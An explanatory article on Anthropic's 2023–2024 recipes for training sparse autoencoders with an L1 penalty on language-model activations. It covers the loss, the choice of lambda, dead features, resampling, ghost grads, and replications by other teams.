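# How Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, 2023 to 2024

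## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the L1 penalty does

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few interpretable parts. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first full recipe for training these autoencoders in October 2023. By May 2024 it had applied a heavily revised recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Both recipes minimize the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activity of the autoencoder's hidden units. The penalty is called L1, after the mathematical term for a sum of absolute values.

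### Activation vectors, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers at each of many places in the network. Each of these lists is called an activation vector.

Anthropic's autoencoders take their input from either the residual stream or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The residual stream is a vector that passes through the whole model; each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. The MLP layer is a block within each layer of the model. It multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP layer's neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues,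 2023) used the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer model whose residual stream had 128 numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute.

Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, which makes the layer hard to interpret neuron by neuron. One neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

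A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, which is tolerable only if few concepts are present at once. The hypothesis therefore requires each concept to be rare.

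Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that fires for two. Because of this result, they stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one kind of input, and instead decomposed the activations of trained models. It is still unclear how poor a unit the neuron is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as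 sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction

The autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. Each hidden unit is called a feature. The encoder computes a score for each feature by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and adding a bias. A function called ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero, which switches those features off for that token. The resulting value is the feature's activation. The decoder stores a direction for each feature, called its decoder column. It computes the reconstruction by multiplying each column by its feature's activation, summing the results and adding a separate bias.

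In symbols, for an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and an autoencoder with $m$ features:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $W_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are the encoder's weights and bias, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the decoder's bias. (The 2023 version also subtracts $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the input before encoding.) Training adjusts all of these to minimize a loss, averaged over a large set of activation vectors:

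$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ. Because ReLU leaves no negative activations, the sum of the activations' absolute values equals the sum of the activations.

The penalty works only if the length of the decoder columns is limited. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would give the same reconstruction at half the penalty. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each column for this reason. So did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who arrived independently at the same kind of loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

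One feature the autoencoder learned from the one-layer model fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5. No single neuron is equivalent to this feature, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In a blinded comparison of 162 features and neurons, one of the paper's authors scored interpretability on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

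### Why the penalty sums activations instead of counting them

The aim is to explain each activation vector with as few features as possible, so the obvious quantity to penalize is the number of active features. Averaged over tokens, this number is called the L0. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, cannot minimize it directly, because it adjusts each weight according to how a very small change in that weight would affect the loss. When a feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the number of active features stays the same. It changes only when an activation reaches zero, so everywhere else its slope is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. Searching for the best small set of features is not efficient either, since the exact problem is NP-hard.

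The sum of the activations has a usable slope. Lowering any active feature's activation by a small amount lowers the penalty by λ times that amount, whether the feature is strong or barely on. The L1 penalty produces true zeros because this slope is constant. With a penalty on squared activations, the slope would shrink as an activation approached zero, which would tend to leave many small values.

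A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 5) and the decoder has no bias and two columns of length one, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Feature activations of 5 and 1 reconstruct the vector exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 5). Feature activations of 5 and 0 give (3, 4), which is off by 1 in the second coordinate.

| Code | Active features | Sum of activations | Squared error | Loss | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 2 |
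|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6λ | 3 | 12 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 + 5λ | 3.5 | 11 |

The exact code has the lower loss when λ is below 1, and the sparser code does when λ is above 1. Real training can also produce activations between those of the two codes. At λ = 1, both codes have a loss of 6, but activations of 5 and 0.5 give a loss of 5.75. This is an example of shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make active features weaker than accurate reconstruction requires.

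Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used artificial data to test whether minimizing this loss finds meaningful directions. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions, mixed a few at a time into artificial activation vectors, and trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the result. To their slight surprise, the decoder columns came close to the original directions, and this held for values of λ spanning almost a factor of ten. When λ was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well and still miss the directions, so a low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence of good features. In a real language model, nobody has the true directions to check against, so choosing λ requires judgment.

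More powerful algorithms exist for this kind of problem, which is known as sparse dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues tried several before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it scales easily to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself can't extract. An autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities.

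### How researchers measure an autoencoder

The L0 measures sparsity. Accuracy has two common measures. The MSE, or mean squared error, compares activation vectors with their reconstructions. Loss recovered looks at the effect on the language model: researchers replace the true activations with the reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They compare this with the damage from deleting the activations altogether:

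$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

For the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 79%, meaning that using the reconstruction hurt the model's performance 21% as much as deleting the MLP layer. They think such percentages are overestimates, because a model with its MLP layer deleted may be an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high values.

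Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* includes runs that show how λ affects these measures. The three runs below used 131,072 features on the MLP layer of a one-layer model.

| λ | L0 | Sum of activations | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

λ fixes a price per unit of activation, and the number of active features that results depends on the data. On an MLP layer in a four-layer model, λ = 2 gave an L0 of 264.

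Feature density is the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires. The densities of all the features add up to the L0, so in the run with λ = 5 the average feature fired on about 3 tokens in 10,000. A dead feature is one that has not fired over some large number of tokens. Since its activation is always zero, it usually receives no gradient from the loss, and without some intervention it tends to stay dead while still taking up memory and computation. The threshold for calling a feature dead varies between documents, so their counts of dead features are not directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired over 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. The threshold was 2 million tokens in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and 10 million in the April issue and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

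Any method can reach a lower error by allowing a higher L0, so researchers compare two training methods by training each at several sparsity levels and plotting error against L0. If one method's curve lies below the other's throughout, that method has a lower error for the same number of active features, and researchers call it a Pareto improvement. None of the three runs in the table is a Pareto improvement on another, since each sparser run has a higher error.

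Such plots need to be read with care, because Anthropic reported cases in which training for twice as long with half as many features changed the MSE and the L1 by less than 1% but cut the L0 by 30%. A better curve also doesn't guarantee better features. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers described replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which flattens out for strong activations. This gave a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret.

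### The documents

Anthropic describes its methods in two long papers and a series of short updates. It asks readers to treat the updates like preliminary results a colleague presents for a few minutes at a lab meeting. For many of the changes they describe, the updates don't include a full set of controlled comparisons.

- **October 2023:** Bricken and colleagues publish *Towards Monosemanticity*, with the original recipe for a one-layer transformer.
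- **January 2024:** Anthropic introduces ghost grads, an extra loss term meant to revive dead features.
- **February 2024:** Anthropic proposes an explanation for a large cluster of features that almost never fire, and reports the tanh experiment.
- **March 2024:** In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team withdraws several earlier recommendations, ghost grads among them, because other changes have made them unnecessary.
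- **April 2024:** Anthropic sets out a new recipe, in which decoder columns can have any length and the penalty takes that length into account.
- **May 2024:** Templeton and colleagues publish *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper appeared on arXiv two years later, in May 2026.
- **June 2024:** In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team compares its standard autoencoders with two newer designs from other laboratories, Gated and TopK.
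- **January 2025:** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a recipe without the L1 penalty. It combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that has a learned threshold for each feature.

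## The 2023 recipe for a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues developed their recipe on about the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. It has one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one MLP block. They expected such a small model to contain fewer features than a large one, so a small autoencoder might capture most of them. Training a small autoencoder takes little compute, which makes it practical to repeat many times with different settings. Having only one layer also makes it easier to see what a feature does, because the steps from the MLP layer to the model's output are almost linear. Multiplying a feature's decoder column by the weights in between shows roughly which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

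Anthropic trained the one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset, rather than on its internal data, to make the work easier to reproduce. The researchers hypothesized that training for this long might give the model cleaner representations in superposition.

### Data and learning rate

To collect activation vectors, Anthropic's researchers ran the model on 40 million separate stretches of text, called contexts, and recorded the outputs of all 512 neurons. They kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each context, 10 billion in total, and shuffled them so that each batch would mix many contexts. The autoencoder then trained for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, using about 8.2 billion vectors without repeating any.

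Bricken and colleagues used so much data mainly to find rare features. A feature that fires on one token in a million appears about 8,200 times in 8.2 billion vectors, but only about 50 times in 50 million. They also found that more data made features subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. They could have reached the same number of vectors by taking more tokens from each context or by repeating the data, but both seemed to increase the number of dead features.

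It is less clear that shuffling matters. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a December 2023 post by a researcher outside Anthropic, tested parts of the recipe on another one-layer model. Three runs without shuffling did better on L0 and loss recovered than runs with it. The researcher was surprised and did not recommend dropping shuffling. Most of the runs used about 245 million tokens, or 3% of what Bricken and colleagues used, and the data loader already shuffled the order of the documents.

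Bricken and colleagues also tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Lower rates gave a lower loss and more features that looked real, if training ran for long enough. Reducing the rate during a run did not improve results further. In the December 2023 test, lower rates raised L0 without improving the loss recovered, but the author stopped those runs early, so they are weak evidence about long training.

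### The number of features

The autoencoders ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Bricken and colleagues came to think that the exact number matters less than they had expected, because features split as the autoencoder grows. For example, the autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64 text, which represents binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more. A small autoencoder therefore seems to give a coarse summary of the features that a larger one finds.

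Reconstruction does improve with size. Loss recovered was 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072 features and λ = 0.004.

### The loss and the scale of λ

The 2023 autoencoder has the form given earlier, but also subtracts the decoder's bias from the input as a pre-encoder bias. During training, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features, a step they call resampling.

There is an ambiguity in how they define the loss. Their formula contains the squared length of the error vector, which is a sum over all 512 neurons. In the accompanying text, however, they state that the squared error is a mean over the vector's elements, while the L1 penalty is a sum. On that reading, the loss for one activation vector is

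$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad n = 512$$

Averaging the squared error instead of summing it changes the meaning of λ by a factor of 512. Multiplying the whole loss by $n = 512$ doesn't change which weights minimize it, so λ = 0.004 with an averaged error is equivalent to λ ≈ 2.05 with a summed one. Each unit of activation therefore has to reduce the summed squared error by more than about 2 to lower the total loss.

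Even after this correction, the value is not comparable with the default of λ = 5 that Anthropic gave in April 2024, because by then the team was rescaling its activation vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying every vector by a constant $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ but the penalty only by $c$, so λ must also grow by a factor of $c$ to keep the same balance. For 512 neurons, $c$ is 22.6 divided by the original average length. The 2023 value of 0.004 therefore corresponds to about 46 divided by that length, so converting it requires knowing the length. The conversion from averaged to summed error also depends on the number of neurons. The December 2023 test averaged the error over 2,048 neurons and used λ between 0.008 and 0.016, which is equivalent to between 16 and 33 with a summed error.

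Another reason to use squared error is that, unlike training on token prediction, it doesn't necessarily reward polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues therefore thought the autoencoder's own hidden units could avoid polysemanticity.

The L1 penalty may bias the autoencoder toward features that are too specific. In one of the larger autoencoders, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Suppose the language model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features would reconstruct the sum of these directions with activations that total 2. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing along the diagonal between them, would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the combined feature incurs a smaller penalty.

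Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may push too far toward sparsity, but they think some of these combined features are real. A model that represented "the" and "physics" separately could only add together the words that tend to follow "the" and the words common in physics. A dedicated feature for the combination lets the model predict physics nouns more sharply.

### Separate encoder and decoder weights

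Many autoencoders with one hidden layer use tied weights, which means the encoder detects each feature with the same direction as the feature's decoder column. Bricken and colleagues let the two directions differ because decoder columns overlap when there are more features than dimensions, and the best direction for detecting a feature is then usually not the one it adds to the reconstruction.

If two features have decoder columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the activation vector (3, 4) is exactly 5 times the first column, so the second feature should be off. The vector (0, 4) is 4 times the second column, so the second feature's activation should be 4. A tied encoder takes the dot product of each vector with (0, 1) and gets 4 both times, so no bias can make it respond correctly to both. An untied encoder can instead use the direction (−4/3, 1), which gives the required scores of 0 and 4. This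 direction is perpendicular to the first feature's column, so the first feature no longer interferes. With far more features than dimensions, no direction can be perpendicular to all the other columns, so the encoder can't remove all interference this way.

The trained autoencoders show this pattern. The three base64 features have similar decoder columns, but their encoder directions tilt further away from each other, which helps to tell the features apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, measured the effect in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. Leaving out features that almost never fired, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, where 1 would mean that they were identical. (In the example above, it is 0.6.)

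These observations show that an autoencoder uses the extra freedom of untied weights, but they don't show how much worse a tied one would be. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence. They tied their weights because they expected the directions for detecting and representing a feature to be nearly the same, because tying halves the memory needed, and because it leaves no doubt about which direction is the feature. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it reduced performance somewhat on MLP layers, where separate weights also kept more features alive. Bricken and colleagues worked on an MLP layer, so leaving the weights untied was probably the right choice for them.

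### Why they chose a weak algorithm

Classical dictionary learning alternates between two steps. It holds the decoder columns fixed and searches for the best sparse activations for each vector, which can take many iterations per vector. It then adjusts the columns to fit those activations. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so its activations only approximate what the search would find.

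Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method, which is less likely to find information that the language model can't use, but the choice had not been obvious a few months earlier. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team used a classical method for its experiments on artificial data. Its concerns about what such methods might find were a reason to use autoencoders instead, but it had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. It hoped for a method with the advantages of both.

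Cunningham's team made the same choice for a similar reason. In a follow-up post, *sparse autoencoders future work*, the team wrote that an autoencoder probably reflects what the language model computes better than an iterative search does, but that an iterative search might produce a better set of features. Neither team's argument rules out that possibility. Both assume that a feature matters only if the model can read it, and the similarity between an autoencoder and an MLP layer is only indirect evidence that the autoencoder finds such features.

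### How they judged a run

Bricken and colleagues wanted a single number that would measure whether a run had succeeded, but they didn't find one. Their main candidate, total information, came from the May 2023 update, which proposed defining features as the simplest way of breaking down the activations. It estimates how much information it takes to record both the decoder columns and the feature activations. More columns take more information to record, but they can make the activations sparser, so that the activations take less. The best number of features should balance these two effects.

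The team estimated total information by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and giving more weight to entries in less common bins. The measure worked well on artificial data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. Solutions with the true number of features gave the best trade-off between total information and error, and a plot of the two quantities visibly "bounced" at that number. A similar bounce in a real model would have been significant evidence that the model has a definite set of features.

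On the one-layer transformer, however, total information did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed. A run with hundreds of active features per token and a low error could score better than a sparser run with a higher error. Cunningham and colleagues plotted sparsity against error as λ varied and found a smooth curve with no bump or knee. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break down the activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) later returned to description length as a criterion for sparse autoencoders.

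Instead of using total information, Bricken and colleagues judged their autoencoders in several rougher ways. They read features by hand, checked the reconstruction error, and tested methods on toy data for which they knew the right answer. They also plotted histograms of feature density to see how many features a run had found and how rare the rarest were. The histograms were quick to produce and, in their experience, a decent proxy for quality. Larger autoencoders kept finding more features and rarer ones, which suggests the team had not exhausted the features of even this small model.

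Some features fire too rarely to be useful, so counting every feature that isn't dead would overstate a run's success. In the run with 4,096 features, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups when they assessed how interpretable the features were.

For that assessment, they looked beyond the examples on which a feature or neuron fires most strongly, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in those examples. In the blinded comparison of features and neurons, the rater saw examples from the full range of activations and scored 412 intervals of activation strength separately. The scores still come from a single rater, however.

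Bricken and colleagues also automated the evaluation by having Claude explain each feature and then use the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. Features scored higher than neurons on this test as well. As a control, the researchers shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. This autoencoder's features had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on just one particular token, which makes them trivial to explain. But the human rater preferred the features from the trained model, so someone who tuned the recipe by the automated score alone could end up with worse features.

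A second control supports the claim that the recipe finds something stable. Bricken and colleagues trained another language model that differed only in its random seed and applied the same recipe to it. They matched each feature from the first model to the feature from the second whose activations correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

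### Evidence from other teams

Bricken and colleagues offered "intuition and anecdotal evidence" for each change rather than controlled tests, because they had made the changes at different times and the changes can interact. Results from other teams are therefore more valuable, although none of those teams followed the recipe exactly.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Nanda |
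|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer, ReLU | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One layer, GELU |
| Main target | MLP layer | Residual stream | MLP layer |
| Activation vectors | 8.2 billion, used once | 5–50 million, used 1–3 times | 2 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate | Tied | Separate |
| Rarely active or dead features | Reset to fit badly reconstructed inputs | Left alone | Reset to random weights |

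Cunningham's team and Anthropic's both built on *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which researchers at Conjecture tested an L1 autoencoder on artificial data. Cunningham's team used a simple version with a bias in the encoder but none in the decoder, and a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. On the residual stream, its features scored higher on automated interpretability than those from several standard methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

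In MLP layers, the features they found were often more interpretable than neurons, but so many were dead that there could be fewer live features than neurons. The additional steps in Anthropic's recipe might help with this. We can't tell from the comparison which steps matter, because the two teams also used different language models and very different amounts of data.

Nanda's replication is closer to the original. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a publicly available one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. He concluded that the core results seemed to replicate, even though the model's activation function and training data differed from the original's. The autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss. After he set aside features that almost never fired, six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable.

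Nanda's replication confirms the general finding more than the details of the recipe. The sample of features was tiny, about 60% of all the features almost never fired, and a bug kept the decoder columns from staying at length one. His first few autoencoders failed because λ was too high, which left almost every feature dead. He also found that replacing the MLP activations with their average gave a loss recovered of 25%, so part of any such score requires no information about the individual token.

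Nanda also questioned training the autoencoder on the MLP layer's activations. His model's MLP layer has 2,048 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations cannot affect what the model does. The same is true of the model that Bricken and colleagues used, which goes from 512 neurons to 128 dimensions. The reconstruction error counts mistakes in those dimensions as much as any others, so the autoencoder uses some of its capacity on information that the model discards. Nanda suggested training on the MLP layer's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller.

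The December 2023 test was the most thorough comparison of the recipe's parts. Its author judged the number of features to be the most important choice, followed by resampling. The evidence for this ranking is limited because the runs were short and the measures ignored interpretability. The ranking does fit the problems Anthropic reported in April 2024, when the team wrote that with large numbers of features, the 2023 setup frequently produced a higher loss, many dead features, or many nearly identical features.

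## Reviving dead features: resampling, ghost grads and neither

In the 2023 setup, the share of features that died grew with the size of the autoencoder. By January 2024, Anthropic was reporting that more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could easily be dead, even though the recipe included a way to revive them. Over the next three months, the team replaced its revival method, found a bug in the replacement, and then stopped using either method.

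### Why features die

While feature $i$ is on, the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction error vector. Gradient descent lowers the activation whenever this slope is positive. With λ = 5 and a decoder column of length one, the slope is positive when the error's component along the column is below 2.5. If a feature's column points in a useless direction, that component rarely reaches 2.5, so the penalty pushes the feature's score (the value before ReLU) down almost every time it fires.

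When a feature's score is negative, the feature is off and ReLU has a slope of zero, so no gradient reaches its encoder weights or bias, whether from the L1 penalty or the rest of the loss. Its decoder column gets no gradient either, because that gradient is proportional to the activation. If the score is negative on every input, the feature's own weights stop changing. Anthropic described the L1 penalty killing features before they find a useful direction as "a constant struggle".

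In the 2023 recipe, a dead feature could still come back by accident because the encoder subtracted the decoder's bias from every input. Training kept adjusting that bias to reduce the reconstruction error, which shifted the scores of every feature, including dead ones. Bricken and colleagues found more dead features when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, or training ran for too many steps. The choice of optimizer also affected how many features died.

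Some features are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced the difference to the average activation vector, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and all biases start at zero, its initial score is

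$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can make the score positive. Simon and colleagues define γ as the length of the average vector divided by the size of the variation around it. They estimate that ReLU leaves a fraction Φ(−4.26/γ) of features silent on a sample of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about one feature in 100,000 at γ = 1 and a third of features at γ = 10.

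Bricken and colleagues already removed the constant term in 2023 by starting the bias at the center of the data. Simon and colleagues could also train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried. A large average vector is therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's dead features. Simon and colleagues mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the highest scores and have no L1 penalty. They note that ReLU autoencoders lose further features to sparsity pressure during training, but they did not analyze this loss.

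### Resampling in the 2023 recipe

The resampling procedure that Bricken and colleagues used had six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find all features that have not fired during the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a selection probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw a vector using these probabilities, rescale it to length one, and use it as the new decoder column.
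5. Rescale the same vector to 0.2 times the average length of the live features' encoder weights, use it as the new encoder weights, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for all the weights and biases that have changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new features on the worst cases. With only three inputs, whose losses are 1, 2 and 3, the squares add up to 14:

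| Loss on the input | Squared loss | Selection probability | Probability without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 64.3% | 50.0% |

An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to provide the new direction. Because the draw is random, the dead features don't all get their directions from the input with the highest loss.

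The short encoder weights and the zero bias make a resampled feature fire only weakly, and only on inputs similar to the one it copies. Bricken and colleagues wanted to disturb the rest of the autoencoder as little as possible. The last step is necessary because their optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each update using running averages of past gradients, and a resampled feature's averages were computed for its old weights.

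A feature reset at step 25,000 has 12,500 steps to settle before the next window opens, and it must then fire at least once by step 50,000 to avoid being reset again. The last check comes at step 100,000 of 1 million, so nothing resets features that die later. This is probably one reason the run with 4,096 features still ended with 168 dead ones.

Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of features that looked interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead features new random weights. Bricken and colleagues suggested that it might work by giving the network more chances to find promising directions. But the loss jumped at each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

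*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports much the same pattern in work done outside Anthropic. Loss recovered rose sharply at nearly every resampling point. L0 also jumped, then quickly fell back to slightly above its earlier level. On autoencoders with about 131,000 features, random reinitialization was significantly worse than a close variant of Anthropic's method, since it lowered L0 only slightly but reduced loss recovered a lot.

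The post ranks a temporary cut in the learning rate third, just behind resampling and ahead of the learning rate itself and shuffling. The cut was the author's own addition. At the start of training and after each resampling, the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its normal value and rose back over 1,000 steps. This improved results, though less than resampling did. The cut may work by reducing the disruption that resampling causes, which would fit the spikes Anthropic saw, but the author didn't test this.

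### Ghost grads

Ghost grads, which Anthropic proposed in January 2024, give dead features a gradient at every training step instead of resetting them a few times per run. The method treats a feature as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens. For each activation vector, it then works as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction and its error $\mathbf{r}$ as usual.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead features, replacing ReLU with the exponential function. If $D$ is the set of dead features, their combined output is $\mathbf{g} = \sum_{i \in D} \exp(z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$.
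3. Multiply this output by a factor $s$ that makes it half as long as $\mathbf{r}$.
4. Compute the squared distance between $\mathbf{r}$ and $s\mathbf{g}$.
5. Multiply that distance by a factor $c$ that makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction error, and add the result to the loss.

In symbols, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|\mathbf{r} - s\mathbf{g}\|_2^2, \qquad s = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|_2}{2\|\mathbf{g}\|_2}, \qquad c = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{r} - s\mathbf{g}\|_2^2}$$

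The gradient calculation treats $s$ and $c$ as constants. Otherwise the term would be useless for training, because its value always equals the ordinary reconstruction error, whatever the dead features do.

The exponential function gives dead features a slope that training can use. At a score of −3, ReLU outputs 0 and has a slope of 0, while the exponential outputs about 0.05 and has a slope of about 0.05. The exponential is also always positive, so a dead feature can contribute more only by raising its score toward zero.

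Scaling the output to half the length of the error lets gradient descent raise the score of a dead feature whose column points close to the error's direction. Suppose the error has length 2 and the only dead feature has a column pointing exactly along it. The scaled output has length 1, so a stronger activation would bring it closer to the error, and gradient descent raises the feature's score. At full length, the output would already match the error, and the gradient would be zero. For a single dead feature, the gradient raises the score only on inputs where the column lies within 60 degrees of the error. On other inputs, it lowers the score but still turns the column toward the error.

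Anthropic found that ghost grads left very few dead features, and often none. With the same number of live features, autoencoders trained this way did as well as resampled ones or better. But the method roughly doubled the compute the autoencoder needed.

Ghost grads can still be worth the extra compute. If half the features in a resampled autoencoder die, an autoencoder half its size, trained with ghost grads, has about as many live features for about the same compute. Ghost grads therefore take less compute per live feature whenever more than half the features would otherwise die, which is roughly what Anthropic described for its largest autoencoders.

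### The bug and the retraction

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug in its code that had marked every feature as dead for the first steps of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, measured as the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty, without the ghost term.

In the February update, the team was also much less confident about the method. Ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but they made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team wrote that it didn't understand well when or why they helped.

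In March, Anthropic withdrew the recommendation. After other changes to its training, including bug fixes, it no longer saw a meaningful improvement from ghost grads. The team withheld the details of those changes until it had vetted them further. The March result shows that a better training setup made ghost grads unnecessary, but not that they had never worked.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Rajamanoharan (2024), in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, compared ordinary training, resampling and ghost grads by plotting loss recovered against L0. Ghost grads in their original form did better than ordinary training but typically worse than resampling.

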